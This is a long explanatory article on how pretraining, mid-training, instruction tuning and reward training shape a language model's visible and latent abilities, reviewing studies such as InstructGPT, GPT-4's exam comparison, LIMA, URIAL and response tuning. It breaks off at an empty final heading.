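# Where a language model's apparent understanding comes from: pretraining, instruction tuning and reward training

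## How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers first train a model to predict very large amounts of text, which produces a *base model*. They then tune it with example replies and with reward signals, which are numbers that rate its output. Together, this tuning is called *post-training*. A base model is awkward to use and often looks ignorant, whereas the tuned model answers questions, follows instructions and seems to understand what people want. Researchers disagree about what post-training contributes to this change. It may create new abilities, make existing ones easier to access, improve how the replies look or give the model a different character, and it may well do more than one of these.

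### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product with one factor per token:

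$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. As *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's textbook on post-training, explains, training aims to make the negative logarithm of this probability small. Written out token by token, the loss is

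$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\log P_\theta(x_1) - \log P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) - \cdots - \log P_\theta(x_T \mid x_{<T})\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the training texts. A token that the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore shifts probability towards the tokens that people wrote. This takes much more than grammar, since a model will predict the end of "The capital of France is" badly unless something in its parameters links France with Paris.

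Nothing in the loss favours answering a question, though. Web pages contain quizzes, exam papers and lists of frequently asked questions, so a question is often followed by another question. In the standard example, from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the same textbook, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that untuned models also tend to repeat the question, add background to it, or answer in a way people find incoherent or unhelpful.

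A larger model does not lose these habits. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, produced after the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation correctly begins with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, also correctly named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

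### Pretraining and mid-training

Training on raw text is called *pretraining*, and it uses most of the data. Commercial developers publish little about their recipes, so the best-documented case is an open model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with their data, code and intermediate versions. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. For the larger model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

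Developers now usually add a stage between the two, called *mid-training*, in which they continue next-token prediction on a smaller and better selection of text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening chosen abilities, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, without losing general competence. The stage's boundaries are loose, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term still has no standard definition. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024.

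The data used at this stage matters a great deal for any argument about base models. The Olmo 3 team mid-trained on 100 billion tokens. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, they generated a hundred similar ones with solutions. They also added instructions paired with replies, and long stretches of step-by-step reasoning called "thinking traces", many of which came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In a short trial, one set of these traces raised a mathematics score by about 14 points over a baseline that already contained mathematics and code. The team also compared models trained on different whole mixtures. The model whose mixture was weighted towards mathematics, code and thinking traces scored 60.8 on their mathematics tests and 35.6 on code, while the one whose mixture was weighted towards general question answering scored 27.5 and 11.9.

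Before post-training begins, a recent base model has been trained on many instructions with good replies and on much worked reasoning. An ability found in such a model was there before post-training, but it may not have come from ordinary web text.

### Instruction tuning

The first stage of post-training is *instruction tuning*, also known as supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good reply and train the model to predict the reply. The loss is the one from pretraining, except that it leaves out the tokens of the instruction, so the model learns to produce replies and not to imitate users:

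$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

From here on, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply, and $\pi_\theta$ is the *policy*, meaning the language model treated as a source of replies. Each pair goes into a fixed layout, the chat template, in which special tokens mark where the user's message and the assistant's message begin and end. When someone later uses the model, the software adds the marker for the assistant's turn to the end of the prompt, so the most likely continuation is a reply. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) says the only change in the model is that it now has a stronger tendency to complete a question with an answer.

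Training at this stage takes smaller steps than pretraining does. For OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the peak learning rate (which sets the size of each step) was thirty times smaller than in pretraining. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* also describes an exercise in which a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 at first rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers to the same prompts and then stops.

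### Learning a score from human comparisons

Writing example replies by hand is slow, and an example shows one good reply without showing which alternatives are worse. People can provide that information by comparing replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that became standard. It produced InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3 whose replies graders strongly preferred to the original's. The team first tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example replies. About 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse reply.

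From these pairs the team trained a *reward model*. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply instead of probabilities for the next token. The link between numbers and preferences comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of contests, under which the chance that a person prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ depends on the difference between their scores:

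$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$r_\phi$ is the reward model, with parameters $\phi$. Training makes the human choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the reply that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the winner scores two points more, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points less, the loss is 2.13. As Lambert points out, only differences count, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

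A reward model gives a rough estimate of what certain people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. When the team trained reward models on comparisons from four fifths of the labellers and tested them on comparisons from the rest, the models predicted the preferred reply 69.6% of the time. The score reflects whether a reply is true only to the extent that the labellers noticed.

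### Training against the score

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train the assistant. The software draws a prompt, the model generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that tokens in high-scoring replies become more probable. (InstructGPT's algorithm, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, limits how far each update can go.) The objective has two parts:

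$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The left part is the average score of the replies that the model itself generates. The right part is the *KL penalty*. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the instruction-tuned one. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

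$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the tuned model moves towards replies that are rare under the reference model. The number $\beta$ scales the penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, a reply that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses about 0.12 points of reward. The reward model is only a proxy for quality, so training without the penalty can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Even with the penalty, Ouyang and colleagues saw results drop on several public benchmarks, and they reduced the drop by mixing ordinary next-token training back in.

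Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, a method called direct preference optimisation. Models can also generate the pairs. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred reply from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected reply from one with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model reasons better.

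### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks nobody has to guess what a grader would like. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, for training that replaces the reward model in the objective above with an automatic check:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The team set $\alpha$ to 10 and used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with constraints that a program can test. The Olmo 3 team extended the method to programming, where the code is run against test cases, and to open-ended chat, where another language model scores the responses. In practice, then, "verifiable" rewards are not always distinct from the older kind.

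Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 without a KL penalty. They describe leaving it out as common practice by then, and report that training stayed stable. Theories that rely on the penalty therefore do not apply unchanged to every recent model. For each problem, they also have the model generate a group of answers, and score each answer by its reward minus the group's average. If every answer is wrong, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

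Reward training was long a small part of a model's training. Lambert estimates that it took about 5% of the computing for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made RLVR famous in 2025, and he expects the share to keep growing. Training recipes have also become harder to describe as a single sequence of steps. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to match them all. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. Most of the controlled comparisons between base and tuned models involve simpler recipes than these.

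### Counting successes over many tries

A model that samples its tokens at random can fail a problem once and solve it on the next attempt. *Pass@k* takes this into account. It is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose a single answer to some problem is correct with probability $p$. It is wrong with probability $1-p$, all $k$ independent answers are wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

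$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

for that problem. With $p = 5\%$, one try succeeds one time in twenty. With $k = 64$ the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%.

In practice $p$ is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generate a larger number $n$ of answers per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

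$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the proportion of possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had a 28.8% chance of being solved on each try, a hundred tries would have solved practically all of them, so the chances must vary widely. Chen and colleagues show one problem where the chance was 0.9 and another where it was 0.005.

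Pass@k can mislead in two ways. First, it credits luck, since random guessing on a question with four options reaches 99% at $k = 16$. Second, it assumes there is a way to recognise the correct answer among the $k$ samples. A version of Codex with further tuning solved 77.5% of the problems when unit tests picked the best of a hundred samples, but only 44.5% when the chosen sample was the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token.

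### Four questions in place of one

People who chat with an assistant usually form an opinion from a single reply, not from tests on a hundred samples. *Apparent understanding* is what an ordinary user or grader would credit the model with understanding, judging by its replies. This definition leaves open whether a language model understands anything in a deeper sense. Apparent understanding depends on the form of a reply as well as its content. For example, the Llama continuation about 2006 included the right president but would have impressed few readers.

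Post-training changes a model's apparent understanding, but the claim that the reward signal determines what a model understands combines four separate questions. The first is which stage of training supplies an ability, meaning that the model can perform the task at all within a practical number of tries. The second is which stage makes the ability visible in the first reply a user gets. The third is what connects a model's words to the world, so that "Paris" in its output refers to a city and isn't just a token that tends to follow certain others. Predicting human text may be enough for that, or a reward for correct answers may add something that prediction lacks. The fourth is which stage sets the assistant's character, meaning its aims, honesty and manner towards users, all of which can differ between two models of equal ability.

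A model's ability and how much of it is visible can change in opposite directions. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compares a base model, used by plain text completion, with its instruction-tuned sibling, used through the chat interface with a detailed prompt and worked examples. Although the tuned model was made for answering questions, the base model scored 0.116 higher and did better on every type of fact in the test. The two models also received their questions in different forms, so the prompting may have contributed to the gap along with the tuning.

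## Visible ability and latent ability

The form of the questions can affect the result of any test of a language model, not only the comparison of factual recall above. Let $s(m,e)$ be the share of tasks that model $m$ solves under a method of questioning $e$. The method includes the prompt, any worked examples in it, the number of sampled answers and the way a grader finds the final answer. Two quantities then need separate names:

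$$V(m) = s(m, e_0), \qquad R(m) = \max_{e \in E} s(m, e)$$

$V$ is the model's *visible ability*, its score when a user types an ordinary request ($e_0$) and reads one reply. $R$ is the model's best score under any method in $E$, the set of methods that fit a researcher's budget and do not give away the answer. A base model with a high $R$ and a low $V$ has *latent ability*, meaning it can do the task but seldom does so under ordinary prompts. Post-training that raises $V$ and leaves $R$ unchanged is *elicitation*. Post-training that raises $R$ is *creation*, because the model can then do something it could not do before on a practical budget.

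Nobody can try every prompt, so experiments only give a lower bound on $R$. A correct answer shows that a base model has an ability, unless it was a lucky guess, but a wrong answer may only reflect a poor prompt. It is therefore harder to show that later training created an ability than to show that it elicited one the base model already had.

### InstructGPT: better replies, lower test scores

The InstructGPT experiment of 2022 mainly measured visible ability. OpenAI's screened contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, both wrote the example replies and ranked the model's replies. The final training step, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 customer prompts and no further human labels. Ouyang and colleagues then had contractors compare replies to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training.

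Contractors preferred the replies of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred the tuned one 85% of the time. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. Tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain it.

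GPT-3 did better when a well-chosen text came before the user's instruction. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for such a prefix, and the team kept the one that led to the highest score from the reward model. The tuned model won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 without the prefix and 71% against GPT-3 with it. In the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to score differences of 1.73 and 0.90, so a short search for a better prompt removed about half of the tuned model's advantage.

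Individual examples also support this. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. At that rate, four tries would include at least one answer 94% of the time.

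Reward training, however, lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events; and on translation from French to English. Mixing next-token training back in raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the tuned model still trailed GPT-3 on the other three. The contractors strongly preferred the tuned model even though it had become somewhat worse at several tasks. Their preference was about more than manner, since on tasks such as summarising a given text, the tuned models made up information in 21% of replies, against 41% for GPT-3.

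### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's base model with its RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from pretraining.

The prompts gave the base model a good deal of help by starting with problems from a similar exam, each with an explanation and an answer. The model then wrote an explanation for the new problem and chose a letter. After several explained answers, the most likely continuation is another explained answer, so a base model can produce one without any training as an assistant. The comparison is therefore closer to a measurement of $R$ than of $V$.

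Scores rose on 13 of the exams and fell on 15, sometimes by a lot. Since OpenAI also gives the number of questions, the percentages convert into correct answers:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
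| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |

Most of these exams are short. A score of 60% on 40 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance could easily account for the ten-point rise on GRE Quantitative. The medical test has 1,080 questions and a standard error of only about 1.3 points, so chance is a less likely explanation for its fall, but the fall is small.

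OpenAI did not make the same comparison for written answers. It had presented those questions as simple requests, and a base model may respond to a request with another exam question, even if it could have given a good chemistry answer under a better prompt. A grader would give that response no marks, and OpenAI warned that its method probably favours a model that follows instructions. Multiple-choice questions with worked examples have the opposite bias, since they leave little room for a tuned model's advantages, such as staying on the question and stopping at the end. The equal averages are good evidence that RLHF neither added nor removed much exam knowledge, but they do not show that the two models would write equally good essays.

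The exam result also doesn't extend to every multiple-choice test. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong options include popular sayings and misconceptions, GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, and RLHF then brought a large improvement. RLHF also made the model's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers were right. OpenAI describes GPT-4's post-training as RLHF, so the exam result is not direct evidence about the later method of rewarding answers that a program can check.

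### Following instructions without instruction data

Pretraining might give a model the knowledge needed for an exam but not the ability to follow instructions. Two groups tested this possibility in 2024 by removing the instructions from instruction tuning. Ordinary instruction tuning raises $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a reply $y$ given its instruction $x$. *Response tuning* trains on the replies alone and raises $p(y)$, so the model learns what good replies look like but is never shown which instruction each reply answers.

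Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested response tuning with 1,030 replies on two models of 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and an early OLMo. They used AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model picks the better of two replies, with a correction for length. They compared each model with a version of the same base model that had ordinary instruction tuning, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama 2 won 43.3% of the time, and the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. Some training replies begin by restating the request, which might have shown the models how requests and replies go together, but removing these restatements barely changed OLMo's result.

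An identity from probability theory helps to explain why this can work:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y) \cdot \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The first factor is how common the reply is overall, and the second is how strongly the reply and the instruction go together. Response tuning directly trains only the first, so if the tuned model answers the right question, the second must come largely from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by comparing the probability of the correct reply with that of a good reply to some other instruction. The Llama base model gave the correct reply the higher probability in 80.4% of cases, and the instruction-tuned model did so in 77.4%. A perfect score was unlikely because long replies have lower total probabilities than short ones, whatever their content. The base model seldom produces either reply because it gives more probability to text that isn't a reply.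 Response tuning makes replies in general more probable, and the model then tends to give the correct one because it already ranked it above replies to other instructions.

Tuning on quite unsuitable replies can still get a model to answer ordinary questions. The two models won 23.7% and 30.3% of comparisons after tuning on 1,000 school mathematics problems, and 22.9% and 21.9% after tuning on 571 poems. The mathematics-tuned model answered in ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. The exception was models tuned on records of chess games, which responded to nearly everything with more chess moves and did about as badly as the base models. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened because the games' openings are so predictable that the model learned to begin every reply that way.

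They also made Llama 2 follow instructions with no training at all, by multiplying its probabilities by those of a small set of handwritten rules:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a possible next token, $x$ is now all the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The first rule makes the reply more likely to end as it gets longer. The second changes the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens, and the third penalises tokens that the reply has already used. Adding 4 to a token's score multiplies its odds relative to an unaffected token by $e^4$, or about 55. The combined model won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, and removing any single rule cut this to between 10% and 16%. None of the rules depends on what the user asked, so whatever fits the reply to the request must come from the base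 model.

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) ran a similar experiment with newer models and human judges. The judges found 94% of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B's replies unacceptable, compared with 2% after response tuning on a set of 52,000 replies and 1% after ordinary instruction tuning on the same set. The untuned model scored highest on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, averaging 59.9, compared with 56.2 for the instruction-tuned model and 54.1 for the response-tuned model. Tuning made the replies far more acceptable but slightly lowered the test scores, which is hard to explain unless the untuned model already had much of the ability.

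An and colleagues also added 500 refusals to a set of ordinary replies, leaving out the harmful requests that the refusals answered. A response-tuned Gemma 2 9B then refused 72% of harmful requests on average, compared with 24% without the added refusals. Training on complete pairs of requests and replies gave 80%. With a different set of ordinary replies, response tuning gave 65% and training on complete pairs gave 93%.

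Training on instructions paired with responses still helps a model meet specific requirements better than training on responses alone. On a test that splits each instruction into separate requirements, An and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of them after paired training, 69% after response tuning and 36% without tuning. One instruction asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

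These experiments don't show where a base model learned to connect requests with replies. Meta has not disclosed Llama's pretraining data, which may have included instruction data. OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, and its results are much the same, so ordinary web text, which includes many forum threads with questions followed by answers, is probably enough. The standard for success was also modest. A 24% win rate is far better than a base model's, but it still means losing about three comparisons out of four. Hewitt and colleagues judged only one of the three replies they printed from the rule-based model to be really good.

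### What a fair comparison needs

Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models on stories in which a character holds a false belief. All of them received the same text to complete, which ruled out differences in wording. But tuned models are trained to answer questions in a chat template, so a follow-up repeated the test on the 21 tuned models with questions in their own formats. InstructGPT's evaluation had the reverse problem, because customers had written the test prompts for tuned models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the preferences hardly changed. A careful comparison tests models both on a shared prompt and on the prompt that suits each one best.

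Worked examples in the prompt show a base model what form the answer should take. Every model should get the same examples, since a good choice of examples can raise a score by itself. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, uses five hand-picked examples and reports results for 40 models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses this standard to compare base models from different developers. Tuned models can also benefit from worked examples, so giving them only to the base model distorts a comparison between base and tuned models.

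A researcher can also avoid free text altogether and calculate how probable the model finds each possible answer. A base model cannot then lose marks for rambling. The result depends heavily on which text gets the score, however, as Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, found with 95 open models and 88,910 multiple-choice questions. They turned every option into a plain statement, so that a question about a capital city would become "The capital of Australia is Sydney", "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and so on. The model's choice was the statement with the lowest *perplexity*:

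$$\text{PPL}(x) = P_\theta(x)^{-1/N}$$

where $P_\theta(x)$ is the probability of the whole statement and $N$ is the number of tokens in it. Perplexity is low when the model finds the tokens probable on average. Instruction tuning made little difference to accuracy on this measure. It clearly raised accuracy when the models had to read the question and name an option.

Bondielli and colleagues take this to mean that instruction tuning mostly improves how a model gets from its probabilities to an answer, and changes the probabilities much less. That is plausible, but ranking statements does not measure everything a model knows. The larger models did far better when prompted than when their probabilities were used to rank statements, and perplexity also depends on wording unrelated to truth. When the team scored the options inside the original question, the results improved with model size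 much as the prompted results did. Two methods that both use probabilities can therefore give different results for the same model. The study left out reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about the effects of recent reinforcement learning.

Repeated sampling reveals abilities that may not appear in a single reply. For a fair comparison, both models need the same number of attempts, and those attempts must vary to a similar degree. The program that extracts and grades the answers must also accept correct answers in whatever form either model writes them.

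### Current open models

Recent comparisons disagree about whether base or tuned models do better. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested six pairs of base and tuned models, including Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4, on their knowledge of observed statistical distributions. Every tuned model did at least as well as its base model, but all the models did poorly.

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* They compared eight pairs of base and tuned models, ranging from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to Kimi K2 with about a trillion. A problem counted as solved if any of twenty answers was correct. Without worked examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of the problems and the tuned version 58.2%. For Kimi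 K2, the base version solved 98.9% and the tuned version 67.6%. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt nearly closed the gaps, to 95.4% against 91.5% for Llama and 97.9% against 95.8% for Kimi. With Qwen3 14B, the examples turned a 31-point lead for the base model into a one-point lead for the tuned one.

The sampling probably explains much of the difference. The team got twenty different answers from each base model by starting one from each of the twenty most probable first tokens. They also drew twenty samples from each tuned model, but at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and at this setting it nearly always picks the most probable one, so the samples are close to copies of a single attempt. A model that is right one time in five has a $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or about 99%, chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts, but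 only a 20% chance if the attempts are all copies of one. The tuned models also had to write their answers in JSON, a strict data format, while a small helper model extracted the base models' answers from free text. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left using identical sampling methods to future work.

Eight worked examples probably didn't teach the tuned Kimi K2 enough mathematics to gain 28 points. More likely, it could already solve those problems, but the first prompt didn't elicit that ability. Latent ability is therefore not limited to base models.

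On harder mathematics, scores depended as much on the grading program as on the model. Qwen3 14B's base version led its tuned version by 10.8 points under one program and by 0.8 under another, and for Kimi K2, which version scored higher depended on the program. Both programs could reject a correct answer, for example a bare "C" when the answer key had the letter in brackets with formatting commands around it.

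On medical calculations without worked examples, the base models scored higher in six of the eight pairs, but the sampling was again unequal. The published table also gives two unrelated base models, SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, identical scores in six of seven categories, which looks like an error.

Researchers also can't tell which part of post-training made the difference by comparing two finished models. They need the versions in between. Ettinger and colleagues report results for the base Olmo 3 model and for the versions after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Because these versions are public, anyone can change only the stage of training while keeping the prompt, worked examples and sampling fixed.

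## How little it takes to turn a base model into an assistant

Three handwritten rules, or a thousand replies without their instructions, are enough to make a base model answer many requests. A year before those experiments, a group led from Meta had proposed an explanation in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which they called the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, and that post-training, which they call alignment, teaches the model which formats to use with people. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

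### A thousand examples

To test this, they trained a model, also called LIMA. They took LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, and tuned it on exactly 1,000 prompts with replies, about 750,000 tokens, without reward training. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an older collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 replies themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the replies all had the style of a helpful assistant. For instance, they kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any in the first person.

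For each of 300 new prompts, crowd workers compared one reply from LIMA with one from another model and chose the better one, or marked neither as clearly better. They rated LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. When GPT-4 judged the replies using the same instructions, the results were similar.

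These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour. Most of the rivals also had different base models, so the comparison reflects the quality of the pretraining as well as the tuning. Only a version of Alpaca started from the same LLaMA 65B, and crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA to it even though it was tuned on 52,000 examples. In a smaller trial, the team tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on increasing amounts of filtered Stack Exchange data. A sixteenfold increase did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of the replies, but removing the filters lowered them by half a point on a six-point scale.

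The best evidence for the hypothesis came from conversations. None of the 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange, and in six of ten test chats LIMA failed to follow a request within the first three exchanges. The team then added 30 dialogues to the examples and tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Ten chats are a small test, but a model could hardly learn to converse from 30 dialogues unless it had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

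All of these results depend on how good a reply looks to a judge. The forum essay *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* criticised Zhou and colleagues for not reporting results from benchmark tests, which have right and wrong answers.

### A prompt and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues used no further training in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens in front of every request. The text describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant, then gives three requests with example answers. One request is about renewable energy. In another, the user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy and practical advice while explaining what is wrong with the idea. The answers restate the question, list points where that suits the subject, and close with a short summary. A base model that continues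 this text tends to answer the next request in the same way.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded, from 1 to 5, the helpfulness, clarity, safety and other qualities of replies to 1,000 requests. Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a bare template, 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after Meta's own tuning. Mistral 7B also scored higher with URIAL (4.63) than after its developer's tuning (4.44). The weaker Llama 2 7B scored higher after tuning (4.47) than with URIAL (4.33). Careful prompt writing mattered. With plain examples, but without the description or the polished style, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18.

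Later results were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compares more models on MT-Bench, a test in which a second request follows up on the first. On the first request, URIAL came close to the developers' tuned versions but matched them only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did much worse on the second request, perhaps because its three examples all stop after one answer. LIMA had the same weakness before it was trained on the 30 dialogues. Open models with URIAL were also weak at mathematics and coding, and Lin and colleagues expected that those tasks might still need training.

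### Thirteen changed numbers

Researchers can also train a model while letting very few of its numbers change. A common method, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. If the layer takes in $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers and puts out $d_{\text{out}}$, training adjusts $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ numbers instead of $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and $r = 1$, that means 8,192 numbers in place of 16.8 million.

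In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) and brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. On harder tests, including competition problems, they kept 90% of the improvement from training while changing a thousandth as many parameters. Part of the 91% comes from what the model could already do before this training.

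This worked only with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on examples needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score, possibly because it pushes a model to reproduce every word of every example, while a reward for correct answers leaves the wording open.

### Counting everything in bits

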